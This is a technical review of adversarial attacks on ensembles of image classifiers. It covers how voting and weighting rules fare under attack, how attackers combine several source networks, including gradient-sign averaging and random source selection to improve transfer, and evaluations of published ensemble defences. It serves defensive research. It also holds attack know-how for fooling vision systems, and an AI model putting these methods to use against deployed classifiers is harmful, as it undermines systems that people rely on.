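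Voting can be worthwhile even when members fail often, if the members that fail all name different wrong classes. Suppose that each member fails independently 70% of the time, no two ever name the same wrong class, and the ensemble breaks ties at random. A vote of three then fails 63.7% of the time, and a vote of five fails 45.6% of the time. If the failing members all named the same wrong class, those rates would be 78.4% and 83.7%.

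Real networks' errors scatter much less than that, as Liu and colleagues found with one-step examples. When their optimisation attack fooled both networks in a pair, the two gave the same wrong label 12% to 40% of the time. If errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, that figure would be about 0.1%. Networks probably agree this often because they tend to confuse a picture with the same few similar classes. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined 289,244 adversarial examples that had transferred, some with changes of up to 38 levels. The wrong label was already among the top five classes for the unaltered picture in 71% of cases, and among the top three in 60%. About 85% of the examples made from pictures of dogs were labelled as another kind of dog.

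These figures give a rough estimate of agreement. The top class was the correct one, so the top three contain two wrong classes and the top five contain four. If two networks have the same top five and otherwise err independently, they should agree on a wrong class at least 18% of the time, which is within Liu and colleagues' range. But Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) found in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that even similar networks sometimes gave different wrong labels, whatever the size of the perturbation.

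With independent failures and random tie-breaking, applying the 12% to 40% range to the ImageNet ensemble would lower its failure rate from 40.4% to between 31% and 34%, slightly better than DenseNet-161 alone. If failures overlapped in the most harmful way, the rate would still be 46% to 52%.

The tie-breaking rule also matters. Giving ties to DenseNet-161, the member that fails least often, would lower the range from 31–34% to 28–32%. Some programs choose the tied class that comes first in the class list, so an attacker who knows this can aim for a wrong class near the top. An ensemble can also decline to answer in a tie, which is sensible if a person can check the picture.

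An odd number of members rules out ties only when there are two classes. With two members, any disagreement is a tie. If the more accurate member breaks ties, the ensemble always gives that member's answer.

### Weights proportional to accuracy

Weighting each member's vote by its accuracy often changes nothing in a small ensemble. With three members, each more than 50% accurate, any two weights add up to more than 1 and no single weight exceeds 1, so two members that agree always outvote the third. The weights matter only when all three members name different classes, in which case the most accurate one decides.

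The condition on accuracy is necessary because, with accuracies of 85%, 42% and 42%, the first member would outweigh the other two combined, by 0.85 to 0.84.

For 2k + 1 members, the hardest majority to protect consists of k + 1 members with the lowest weight, w_min, against k members with the highest weight, w_max. The majority is safe if (k + 1)·w_min > k·w_max, or

w_min / w_max > k / (k + 1)

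The ratio must exceed 1/2 for three members, 2/3 for five and 3/4 for seven. The condition also covers votes over more than two classes, because a class that leads by one vote has at most k + 1 votes. It is sufficient but stricter than most ensembles need, because their members aren't all at the two extremes. With five members, a majority of three with 60% accuracy can lose to two with 99%, because their accuracies total 1.80 and 1.98 respectively.

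Networks that people would consider combining usually have much closer accuracies. For the 50-layer and 152-layer ResNets in Su and colleagues' list, the ratio of accuracies is 0.972. With accuracies that close, an ensemble would need at least 71 members before weighting votes by accuracy could overturn a majority. In most practical ensembles, weighting by plain accuracy therefore only breaks ties.

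### Log-odds weights

Log-odds weights, ln(a / (1 − a)), differ far more between members than their accuracies, a, do. Members with accuracies of 99%, 80% and 80% get weights of 4.60, 1.39 and 1.39. The last two weights add up to only 2.77, so the first member decides every vote.

With two classes and independent errors, following the first member is the right decision when the other two both disagree with it. The first member is wrong and the other two are right on 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64% of pictures, while it is right and they are both wrong on 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.96%. Following it is therefore correct in about six out of seven such disagreements.

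The general proof uses the same comparison. If the two classes are equally common and the members err independently, the odds that class A is correct are a product of one factor per vote. A vote for A from a member with accuracy a contributes a / (1 − a), and a vote for B contributes the inverse. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights, so the class whose votes have the larger total weight is more probable. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, attribute this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and consider independence its only truly restrictive assumption.

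With K classes the best weight has an extra term:

w = ln( a / (1 − a) ) + ln(K − 1)

Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2012), in *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles*, derive this formula for classifiers whose errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, reach the same formula for combining answers from language models. The extra term gives more weight to agreement, because two independent members are unlikely to pick the same wrong class out of many. With ten classes, the 99% member has a weight of 6.79 and the other two have 7.17 together, so they can now outvote it when they agree. With seven or fewer classes, the 99% member still decides every vote, as it does with any number of classes if the weights omit the extra term.

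On ImageNet, the extra term is 6.9 for every member, which makes the weights much more equal. The 99% member then has a weight of 11.5, and each of the others has 8.3. However, the formula overstates the evidence from agreement between two members, because networks that fail together pick the same wrong class far more often than they would if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong classes.

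Log-odds weights are also sensitive to small errors in measured accuracy. The weight rises from 4.60 at 99% to 6.91 at 99.9%, and a member that makes no mistakes on the test pictures gets an infinite weight. For accuracies estimated from few examples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, a − ½, where a is the measured accuracy. In the two-class example, the first member then gets a weight of 0.49 and the other two get 0.60 combined, so together they can outvote the first.

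Even without an attack, the theoretically best rule does not always perform best. Kuncheva and Rodríguez compared majority voting, weighted voting and two more elaborate rules on 73 datasets, using ensembles of 100 decision trees, and found that none was clearly best overall. Majority voting has the advantage of having no weights to estimate.

### Why these weights fail under attack

The proof requires each member's accuracy on the pictures that the ensemble has to classify, and accuracy on ordinary pictures can be a very poor substitute when an attacker has altered the ones being classified. Suppose the attacker's source network closely resembles the 99% member, so that the adversarial examples fool that member 90% of the time and each of the other two only 30% of the time. With two classes, an ensemble using log-odds weights fails whenever the 99% member does, on 90% of the examples. If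 the members fail independently, a simple majority vote fails on 46.8%.

The right weights depend on the attacker's source network, so weighting votes by accuracy measured under attack doesn't solve the problem. In Wu and colleagues' table, DenseNet-161 is much harder to fool than VGG-16 with examples made on VGG-13, but easier to fool with examples made on DenseNet-121. DenseNet-161 should therefore have the larger weight against the first source and VGG-16 against the second, but the defender doesn't know which source the attacker will use. Some published defences instead choose the weights to maximise a provable guarantee.

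Log-odds weighting also counts the same evidence twice when members make the same errors. Consider three members with accuracies of 85%, 80% and 80% and two classes. Their weights are 1.73, 1.39 and 1.39, so the second and third members can together outvote the first. If errors are independent, the ensemble is right 91.2% of the time. If the second and third members always give the same answer, they decide every vote and the ensemble's accuracy falls to 80%, below the first member's 85%. The third member then adds no information, but its vote still gets full weight. A simple majority vote has the same weakness.

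Adversarial examples make networks more likely to err together, particularly networks from the same family. In an ensemble of two VGGs and one ResNet, the VGGs have a majority, and in Wu and colleagues' experiment most examples generated using one VGG also fooled the other.

### Averaging probabilities

With two classes and three members, averaging gives the correct answer if the probabilities for the right class add up to more than 1.5. Averaging and majority voting can disagree in either direction:

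| Probability of the right class, by member | Majority vote | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.05 | right | wrong (0.42) |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.95 | wrong | right (0.62) |

In the first row, one very confident wrong member outweighs two correct ones. If one member gives the right class a probability close to zero, the other two must average more than 75% for that class. In an ensemble of five, the other four must average more than 62.5%, so a single member has less influence as the ensemble grows.

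*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) analyses the average of two networks' predicted probabilities. If both networks classify a picture correctly, the average is also correct, because the right class has the highest probability in both. If only one is correct, the more confident network may determine the result, even if it is wrong.

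Averaging two networks' probabilities can give the right label even when both networks are wrong. Suppose a picture shows a cat. One network gives dog 0.50, cat 0.45 and fox 0.05, and the other gives fox 0.50, cat 0.45 and dog 0.05. The average is 0.45 for cat and 0.275 for each of the others. A vote between the networks' top labels could not produce cat, because neither network ranks it first.

Averaging is most useful against attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, because they leave the correct class a close second. An attack such as PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, and can make a network assign a very high probability to a wrong class. Pushing one member far enough may be enough to change the average, whereas an attacker has to push at least two members past their decision boundaries to change a majority vote of three.

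## Attacks computed on several networks at once

To compute one perturbation on several source networks, as Liu and colleagues did in 2016, an attacker has to combine the networks' outputs into one quantity that has a gradient. The choice of quantity affects which network contributes most to that gradient.

### Averaging losses, logits or probabilities

Let K be the number of sources. Source k produces the raw class scores zₖ, also called logits, and the probabilities pₖ. With y as the correct class, an untargeted attack can maximise any of three losses:

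- Average of the losses: (1/K) Σₖ −ln pₖ(y)
- Loss of the averaged logits: −ln p̄(y), where p̄ = softmax( (1/K) Σₖ zₖ )
- Loss of the averaged probabilities: −ln( (1/K) Σₖ pₖ(y) )

A targeted attack replaces y with the intended label and minimises the loss. Replacing 1/K with unequal weights that sum to 1 favours some source networks over others.

Suppose there are two classes. One source still gives the correct class a probability of 80%, while the other is already wrong and gives it 1%. If the gap between the two logits responds equally strongly to the pixels in both networks, the three losses divide the attack's effort very differently:

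| What the attacker averages | Loss | Pull of the correct network : pull of the wrong network |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 2.41 | 1 : 5 |
| Logits | 1.79 | 1 : 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.90 | 16 : 1 |

The gradient of a network's loss is proportional to 1 − p(y), which is 0.2 for the first network and 0.99 for the second. When losses are averaged, most of the gradient therefore comes from the second network, which already gives the wrong answer. Averaging probabilities multiplies each factor by p(y), so most of the gradient comes from the first network, which is still right. Averaging logits gives the two networks' logits equal weight, although a network whose logits are more sensitive to the pixels would contribute more.

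In a targeted attack, averaging probabilities has the opposite effect and does little to change the output of a network that doesn't yet give the intended label. If three of four source networks give that label a probability of 100% and the fourth gives it 0%, the average is 75% and the loss is only 0.29. Liu and colleagues used this kind of objective, and their source networks gave the intended label for only 63% to 99% of the examples. They point out that the objective does not force any individual network to give that label.

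With many classes, averaging losses pushes each network towards the wrong classes to which it already assigns high probability, whereas averaging logits pushes all the networks towards the same wrong classes. Averaging logits should therefore work better against a voting ensemble, because votes for different wrong classes are counted separately.

### A stand-in for the vote

Attackers usually follow the average gradient of the members' losses, because the gradient of a vote count is zero nearly everywhere. Ravikumar and colleagues describe a variant that averages only over the members that voted for the winning class.

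A high average loss does not guarantee a wrong vote. Consider three members and two classes:

| Probability of the correct class, by member | Average loss | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.000000001 | 6.98 | right |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.57 | wrong |

An attack that only raises the average loss may leave the vote unchanged, as in the first row. An attacker with the defender's weights can guard against this by checking the vote after each step and keeping any picture that changes it.

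### When one network sets the direction

The usual multi-step attack on an ensemble moves each pixel value according to

sign( (1/K) Σₖ gₖ )

where gₖ is the gradient of source k's loss. Ravikumar and colleagues found that one network's gradient tends to dominate this average, especially when the perturbation budget is small, so that the attack fails to fool several networks at once. They call this gradient domination.

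For example, suppose the loss gradients of two networks over four pixels are g₁ = (8, −6, 4, −2) and g₂ = (−1, −2, 1, 1). Their average is (3.5, −4, 2.5, −0.5), which has the same signs as g₁. Moving the first and last pixels the other way would raise the second network's loss, but its gradient is too small to change the signs of the average.

Their remedy, Average Gradient Direction (A-GD), takes the signs before averaging:

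sign( (1/K) Σₖ sign(gₖ) )

The two sets of signs are (+, −, +, −) and (−, −, +, +), and they average to (0, −1, 1, 0). A-GD therefore moves only the two middle pixels, on which the networks agree. With ε = 0.1, the losses change as follows:

| Attack | Change to the pixels | Rise in network 1's loss | Rise in network 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average gradient | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 2.0 | 0.1 |
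| A-GD | (0, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.3 |

If each network makes an error once its loss rises by 0.2, the usual attack fools only the first network, while A-GD fools both. With three networks, A-GD amounts to a majority vote on which way to move each pixel value.

More steps may not fix the problem on their own. A network that assigns the correct class a probability of 99.9% has a factor 1 − p(y) of 0.001, while a network that is confidently wrong has a factor close to 1. A network that is already fooled can therefore continue to dominate the average gradient. Taking the sign of each network's gradient before averaging removes the effect of this factor when there are two classes.

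Ravikumar and colleagues compared the attacks on ensembles for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, with ε = 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5 levels. A-GD succeeded up to 1.56 times as often as the usual attack, with about the same computation. In a test of different budgets on one CIFAR-10 ensemble, the other attacks succeeded nearly as often as A-GD at about ε = 0.03. That is close to the 8 levels common in CIFAR-10 tests, so A-GD matters most for tests with smaller budgets.

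Another attack changed only the pixel values for which all the networks' gradients had the same sign, and it became less effective as the ensemble grew. If signs matched only by chance, they would match on half the pixel values for two networks, a quarter for three and 6% for five. Real gradients from different ImageNet networks are nearly orthogonal, so their signs probably don't match much more often than that.

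In these tests, the attacker had the gradients of every network in the target ensemble, so the results don't show whether averaging signs also improves transfer to a network outside it. Liu and colleagues had earlier computed a separate Adam update for each source network and added the updates together. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so this method should also limit the advantage of a network with large gradients.

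### Transfer to a network outside the set

Liu and colleagues used five ImageNet networks, computing each attack on four of them and testing it on the fifth. The table gives success rates in per cent on their 100 pictures, next to the rate of the best single source for the same target:

| Unseen target | Any wrong label: best single source | Any wrong label: four sources | Intended label: best single source | Intended label: four sources |
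|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81 | 100 | 4 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 87 | 99 | 2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 83 | 98 | 3 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 81 | 94 | 2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 95 | 95 | 1 | 11 |

The untargeted examples from four sources were also less distorted, with a root-mean-square change of about 17 levels, compared with about 23 for those from single sources. GoogLeNet was the only target for which four sources did no better than one, since VGG-16 alone already fooled it 95% of the time.

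The gain is much larger for targeted attacks. Those examples were changed more, by about 30 levels compared with 23, but larger changes had not helped the target label transfer from a single source. The three ResNets were probably easier to attack because two other ResNets remained among the sources each time, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no related network among theirs.

A vote among all five networks would barely help against the untargeted examples. Each example fooled all four networks it was computed on, so the correct class could get at most one vote. At best, it would tie with four different wrong classes.

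These results depended on computing the examples over many steps. When Liu and colleagues computed targeted examples in a single step, those computed on four networks at once transferred no better than those computed on one.

### Mixing depths or mixing families

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* reports several source sets that differ in depth and family. The untargeted attacks had a budget of 20 levels and averaged the networks' outputs with equal weights. They reached these success rates in per cent:

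| Sources | Target: DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 | 87.8 | 94.6 | 97.4 | 84.1 |
| VGG-11 and DenseNet-161 | 86.8 | 62.9 | 80.3 | 94.9 |
| ResNet-34, VGG-16 and AlexNet | 68.9 | 54.6 | 77.9 | 98.1 |

Attacks computed on three ResNets of different depth fooled VGG-13 84% of the time, even though the set contained no VGG. They also did far better against DenseNet-121 than attacks computed on the set drawn from three families, though neither set contained a DenseNet. Adding networks from other families helps little when those networks are weak sources. AlexNet was the worst source in Rozsa and colleagues' study, and attacks computed on the VGGs in this study transferred poorly to other families.

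The targeted attacks come closer to isolating the benefit of adding networks of different depths. VGG-13 and VGG-16 assigned the intended label to only 2.6% of the examples made on ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121. After Wu and colleagues added ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 to the sources, the rates were 10.8% and 12.8%. The added networks were shallower versions of a ResNet already among the sources, and the VGG targets belonged to a different family.

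They also tried a set in which VGG-11 and VGG-13 replaced ResNet-101. Adding the VGG networks raised success against VGG-16 from 12.8% to 42.1%, but removing ResNet-101 lowered success against ResNet-152, another deep ResNet, from 30.3% to 10.1%. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, as in their single-source attacks, improved the results of every set.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, compared the two kinds of variety more directly. They formed a set of four networks of different depths from each of four families, and a mixed set of ResNet-101, VGG-11, DenseNet-161 and DPN-131. DPNs, or dual path networks, combine the connections of ResNets and DenseNets. The attacks averaged the networks' logits and took ten steps, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels.

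The table averages the success rates over six targets: two vision transformers and four defended classifiers. It leaves out VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, which the researchers also attacked, because both belonged to source sets. One version of the attack carried momentum from step to step, and the other smoothed the gradient to imitate the effect of shifting the picture.

| Four sources | With momentum | With shifted pictures |
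|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101 | 65.6% | 74.0% |
| VGG-11, 13, 16, 19 | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| DenseNet-121, 161, 169, 201 | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| DPN-68, 98, 107, 131 | 67.4% | 75.5% |
| One from each family | 71.9% | 78.7% |

Mixing families was 6 to 7 points better than the average single family, but only 2 points better than the DenseNets. An attacker who doesn't know which family works best therefore gains more from mixing than one who does. The experiment doesn't show how much varying the depth within each family contributed, because it didn't include four separately trained copies of one network for comparison.

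Varying the source networks helped much more when the original set lacked the target's type. Yang and colleagues added a fourth source to ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11, then attacked the vision transformer DeiT-B. The success rate rose from 58.8% to 63.7% when the fourth source was ResNet-50, and to 93.8% when it was another transformer, CaiT-S. Against the convolutional network DPN-131, the success rate was already 94.7% with three sources, and ResNet-50 raised it slightly more than CaiT-S did (to 97.5% versus 96.1%).

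### How many sources are worth using

The first-order estimate used earlier for single sources suggests why more sources should help, and why each adds less than the one before. Suppose that all gradients have the same length and that the cosine between any two networks' gradients is c. The cosine between the average of K source gradients and the gradient of an unseen target is then

c · √K / √(1 + (K − 1)c)

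For c = 0.03, which is within the range Liu and colleagues measured, this gives 0.030 for one source, 0.057 for four, 0.107 for 20 and 0.141 for 64. The value cannot exceed √c, which is 0.173 here. Going from one source to four nearly doubles the value, while going from 20 to 64 raises it by about a third.

Adding sources stops helping sooner when the sources resemble one another. If the cosine is 0.3 between any two sources but still 0.03 between each source and the target, combining even an unlimited number of sources raises the cosine with the target to only 0.055, slightly less than with four dissimilar sources.

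A different team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect with up to 64 sources. They drew the sources at random from a varied collection that included AlexNet, VGGs, ResNets and transformers. The attacks were targeted, with a budget of 8 levels and 100 starting pictures. Against the seven ordinary classifiers they used as targets, the success rate followed

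success rate = α · ln K + C

where the constants α and C depend on the target and the conditions of the test. Each doubling of the number of sources therefore adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 to 64 adds as much as going from one to two, but it takes 32 extra networks instead of one. The line must also flatten eventually, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

With only a few source networks, the result varied a lot depending on which ones were drawn. Larger sets also contained more families, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of networks from the effect of their variety.

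Liu and colleagues (2024) also found that the averaged gradient of a standard momentum attack shrank towards zero as they increased the number of sources from 1 to 30, because the individual gradients increasingly cancelled out. They report that the attack eventually stalls, and recommend methods that bring the gradients into closer agreement. An attack that uses only the signs of the averaged gradient still takes full-sized steps when that gradient is small, so the cause is probably a step direction that suits none of the networks well.

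Cancellation did not prevent a similar attack by Yang and colleagues from improving with more sources. Their untargeted momentum attack, which averaged logits with equal weights, succeeded 72.6% of the time with four fixed sources and 93.2% with 20, averaged over eight target models. They may have seen no stall because their budget was larger and their goal was easier.

Using all 20 networks at every step takes about five times as much computation as using four. Yang and colleagues avoid most of that extra computation by drawing four of the 20 at random for each step. This raised the success rate to 88.4%, achieving about three quarters of the gain from using all 20. PGN, a slower attack, succeeded 92.9% of the time with four fixed networks, 95.9% with random selection and 97.6% with all 20.

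They then varied the size of the pool from 4 to 40 while still using four networks per step. Success rose quickly up to a pool of about 20 and more slowly after that. Part of the slowdown may come from the procedure, because an attack that makes ten independent draws of four uses an average of 18 different networks from a pool of 20 and only 26 from a pool of 40.

### Weighting the sources

Other attacks keep the same sources throughout but give them unequal weights. AdaEA, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts the weights to how much each network contributes to the attack. SMER, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, works through the sources in small random batches and also reweights them. Yang and colleagues reran both with four sources. The table gives the average success rate over eight targets and the time needed for 1,000 pictures, using momentum:

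| Method | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 45.2% | 5.4 minutes |
| AdaEA | 45.8% | 53.2 minutes |
| SMER | 56.0% | 100.3 minutes |

When the attack used shifted pictures instead of momentum, AdaEA again gained less than a point over equal weights, and SMER gained almost 14 points. A competing team made these measurements, so AdaEA and SMER may do better with settings chosen by their developers.

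In a separate test, random selection from 20 networks beat AdaEA by about 15 points and SMER by 8, and took under six minutes. AdaEA and SMER had only four networks, so the result is better evidence of the value of additional source networks than of the merits of the weighting rules.

### Number, variety and depth in theory

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, define the transferability error of an adversarial example as the gap between two expected losses over all possible targets: that of the best example within the budget, and that of the example the attacker found. They consider two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and a squared loss. If f is a network's output, y the correct label and f̄ the average output over the networks, then

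expected loss = (f̄ − y)² + variance of f

They call the two terms vulnerability and diversity. Increasing either lowers the transferability error, so they advise attackers to choose sources that are both strong and varied, though they add that attackers can't maximise both terms at once.

An example with a higher expected loss does not always fool more networks. Suppose y = 1 and one example makes two networks both output −1. Both are wrong, and the expected loss is 4 + 0 = 4. If a second example makes them output 1 and −3, the average output is still −1 but the loss is 4 + 4 = 8, although one network is now exactly right. By this measure the second example transfers better, yet it would be less likely to defeat a vote.

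Yao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the transferability error that includes a complexity term. For fully connected sources, this term is at most

(√(2 ln 2 · l) + 1) · B · W / √N

where l is the number of layers, N the number of sources and B the largest size of an input. W takes the largest weight norm found in each layer across the sources and multiplies these together. Four times as many sources halve the limit, whereas more layers raise it. Going from 18 layers to 152 multiplies the part in brackets by 2.6, and offsetting that would take nearly seven times as many sources.

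W can change far more with depth than the bracketed term can. If every layer contributes a factor of 1.1, W is about 6 with 18 layers and about 2 million with 152. If the factor is 0.9, W falls with depth, and deeper source networks have the lower limit.

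## Voting ensembles tested with adversarial examples

The simplest ensemble consists of networks trained separately, with no attempt to make them fail on different pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one on MNIST in 2014. It had twelve maxout networks that differed only in random choices such as their starting weights and the order of the training pictures. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

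With ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the ensemble of twelve networks had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial examples aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples aimed at one member. Keeping the other eleven networks secret would therefore have lowered the error rate by only 3.2 points. In a separate experiment, a single maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples generated against it with the same ε, so the ensemble was hardly better than one network.

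Goodfellow and colleagues don't state how the ensemble combined its members' predictions. The method probably mattered little, because networks fooled by the same digit tend to give the same wrong answer. When a deep maxout network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified adversarial examples made using the maxout network, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% expected by chance.

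Adversarial training helped a single maxout network far more than adding eleven other networks did. It cut the network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the test used the same attack as the training, which made the result look better.

### Ten small networks

Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*. They built ensembles of ten small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They describe the members as voting, but the ensembles average the members' probabilities.

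The networks in the first of the four ensembles differed only in their random starting weights, and those in the second also differed slightly in design. The third ensemble used bagging, in which each network trains on its own random sample of the training pictures, drawn with replacement. The fourth used training pictures with a little random noise added.

The attacker followed either the gradient of one member or the average of all ten members' gradients. FGSM had a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10 (about 8 levels). The basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point, took eight steps with a budget of 0.2 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10 (about 5 levels). The table gives the accuracy left on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

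| How the members differ | FGSM: single network | FGSM: ensemble, one member's gradient | FGSM: ensemble, all gradients | BIM: single network | BIM: ensemble, one member's gradient | BIM: ensemble, all gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 17.8 | 45.4 | 33.0 | 11.9 | 52.3 | 68.3 |
| Design | 16.4 | 43.4 | 31.4 | 11.4 | 52.6 | 67.7 |
| Bagging | 18.2 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 12.8 | 56.2 | 71.7 |
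| Noise in training | 29.7 | 61.0 | 47.1 | 30.8 | 67.4 | 72.8 |

The FGSM results follow the expected order. The ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights had 84.5% accuracy without an attack, 45.4% when the attacker used one member and 33.0% when the attacker used all ten. The one-member attack lowered accuracy by 39 points even though that member supplies only a tenth of the average, so most of the loss must come from transfer to the other nine.

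The BIM results show the opposite pattern, with the ensemble 68.3% accurate when the attacker used all ten networks and 52.3% accurate when the attacker used only one. This can't be a real property of the ensemble, because an attacker who has all ten networks can ignore nine of them, so the 68.3% reflects a weak attack. On MNIST, accuracy was also higher against the gradients of all ten networks (88.8%) than against one member's gradient (65.2%).

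Strauss and colleagues suggest that the members' gradients point towards different maxima and block one another. The step size made this worse, because eight steps of 0.0025 add up to exactly 0.02, and a pixel value reaches that limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. If two of the eight steps go backwards, the pixel value changes by only half the limit. An attack with more steps might have done much better.

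Their comparison with adversarial training is also too favourable to ensembles, because their adversarial training seems not to have worked. Under FGSM on MNIST, the bagging ensemble had 57.2% accuracy, a single adversarially trained network 35.9%, and an undefended network 37.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 82% accuracy against slightly smaller perturbations.

Combining bagging with adversarial training helped under FGSM. When the attacker used all ten gradients, the combination kept 87.0% accuracy on MNIST and 50.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.2% and 35.7% for bagging alone. Averaging also raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5 to 6 points, whereas many defences lower it.

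### How many members the attacker has

An attacker may know some members of an ensemble but not all. Chen and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning*, measured how much each additional known member helps the attacker. They trained ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with different kinds and strengths of weight penalty. Each network had an accuracy above 89%.

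The target ensemble averaged the outputs of six of these networks with equal weights. The attacker used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, on every subset of the six and on four networks outside the ensemble. The attack succeeded more often when the attacker knew more of the ensemble's members, and each extra member tended to raise the success rate by more than the one before.

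Averaging combined with minimal changes would produce this pattern. Suppose the attacker has access to three of the six networks and stops as soon as their average favors the wrong class, 0.51 to 0.49. If the other three networks still give the right class 0.90 on average, the whole ensemble gives it about 0.70 and classifies the example correctly. An attack that used its full perturbation budget would probably need access to fewer networks.

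Chen and Vorobeychik also conclude that different penalties make networks resist each other's adversarial examples, but one of their own experiments casts doubt on this. They found low transfer even between networks trained with penalty strengths of 5 and 4.999999. Such a small difference can hardly have taught the networks different things, so the low transfer more likely comes from training the networks separately and from the attack, DeepFool. Ravikumar and colleagues found that DeepFool examples rarely transfer even between copies of the same network. Chen and Vorobeychik write that FGSM gave similar patterns, but they present results only for DeepFool.

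Their success rates also include images that the source network already misclassified, which they left unaltered. For networks that are about 90% accurate, a success rate near 10% could therefore mean that the attack had no effect.

### Members that already resist attacks

Ravikumar and colleagues chose ensemble members by how poorly adversarial examples transfer between them. Their method, TREND, measures the transfer rate for every pair of candidate networks in both directions, averages the two rates, and selects networks with low averages. The ensemble then takes a majority vote. If no class wins, it uses the answer of a randomly chosen member.

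The candidates with the lowest rates had coarsely quantised inputs, so they rounded each colour value before processing the picture. The main CIFAR-10 ensemble had three ResNet-18s: one with full-precision inputs, one with 1-bit inputs (two possible values) and one with 2-bit inputs (four possible values). The attacker had the gradients of all three, and the recommended attack was A-GD, which averages the signs of the gradients. The budget was ε = 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5 levels.

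Ravikumar and colleagues report that the ensemble was 8.43 times as robust as the full-precision network, but only 1.30 times as robust as the 1-bit network and 1.36 times as robust as the 2-bit one. The 1-bit network alone was therefore about 6.5 times as robust as the full-precision network (8.43 / 1.30), so most of the gain comes from rounding the input rather than from adding the other two networks and voting.

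If these ratios compare accuracy under attack, the full-precision network's accuracy was at most 12%, since the ensemble's can't exceed 100%. Dividing by such a low accuracy can make an ordinary improvement look large.

The small budget also favours the quantised members. With 1-bit inputs, a change of 0.01 has no effect unless the colour value lies within 0.01 of the rounding threshold. If colour values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 2% would be that close. With 2-bit inputs, which have three thresholds, the share would be 6%. At the more common budget of 8 levels, the shares would rise to about 6% and 19%. Rounding also has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere, so the attacker has to substitute an approximate gradient. Part of the measured robustness may come from errors in that approximation.

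Even the factor of 1.30 doesn't come entirely from votes that correct mistakes. With two members and TREND's random tie-breaking, the ensemble's expected accuracy on any set of pictures is the average of the members' accuracies, because it is right whenever both are right and half the time when only one is. It therefore can't be expected to beat its better member on the same pictures. It can still look more robust if the researchers attack each network separately and then attack the ensemble, because a single perturbation has to work against both members. Testing every member on the examples computed for the ensemble would separate this effect from the benefit of the vote.

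On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the full-precision network is 93.3% accurate, compared with 88.2% for the 2-bit network and 78.3% for the 1-bit one. Ravikumar and colleagues include it in the ensemble to raise ordinary accuracy. They also report that larger TREND ensembles, with up to five members, were more robust without losing ordinary accuracy. Those ensembles also contained different kinds of network, so the number of votes isn't the only possible cause.

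*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) combines three adversarially trained networks by majority vote. One was trained with TRADES, one with MART and one on PGD examples. The vote reached a robust accuracy of 57.32%. The paper reports that voting was more robust than each member alone, provided that the members' losses were diverse enough. It also claims that earlier ensembles, which blended probabilities or raw scores, had failed to improve robustness. Strauss and colleagues did report an improvement from averaging probabilities, but their networks were mostly undefended, and their BIM attack on all ten networks was weaker than their BIM attack on one.

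### Members of different depth

None of these experiments varies depth alone. The second ensemble of Strauss and colleagues comes closest, because some of its members had an extra convolutional layer and others had extra filters. Across two datasets, two attacks and two choices of gradient, it was more accurate than the ensemble of identical designs in four of eight comparisons and less accurate in the other four. The largest difference was 4.2 points, in favour of identical designs.

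One extra layer is a small change, so this is only weak evidence about combining, for instance, a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152. TREND's larger ensembles combine ResNet-18s with VGG-11s, but those networks also differ in family, training method and input precision. A clean test would compare three separately trained ResNet-34s with an ensemble of ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-101, using the same attack and recording every member's predictions.

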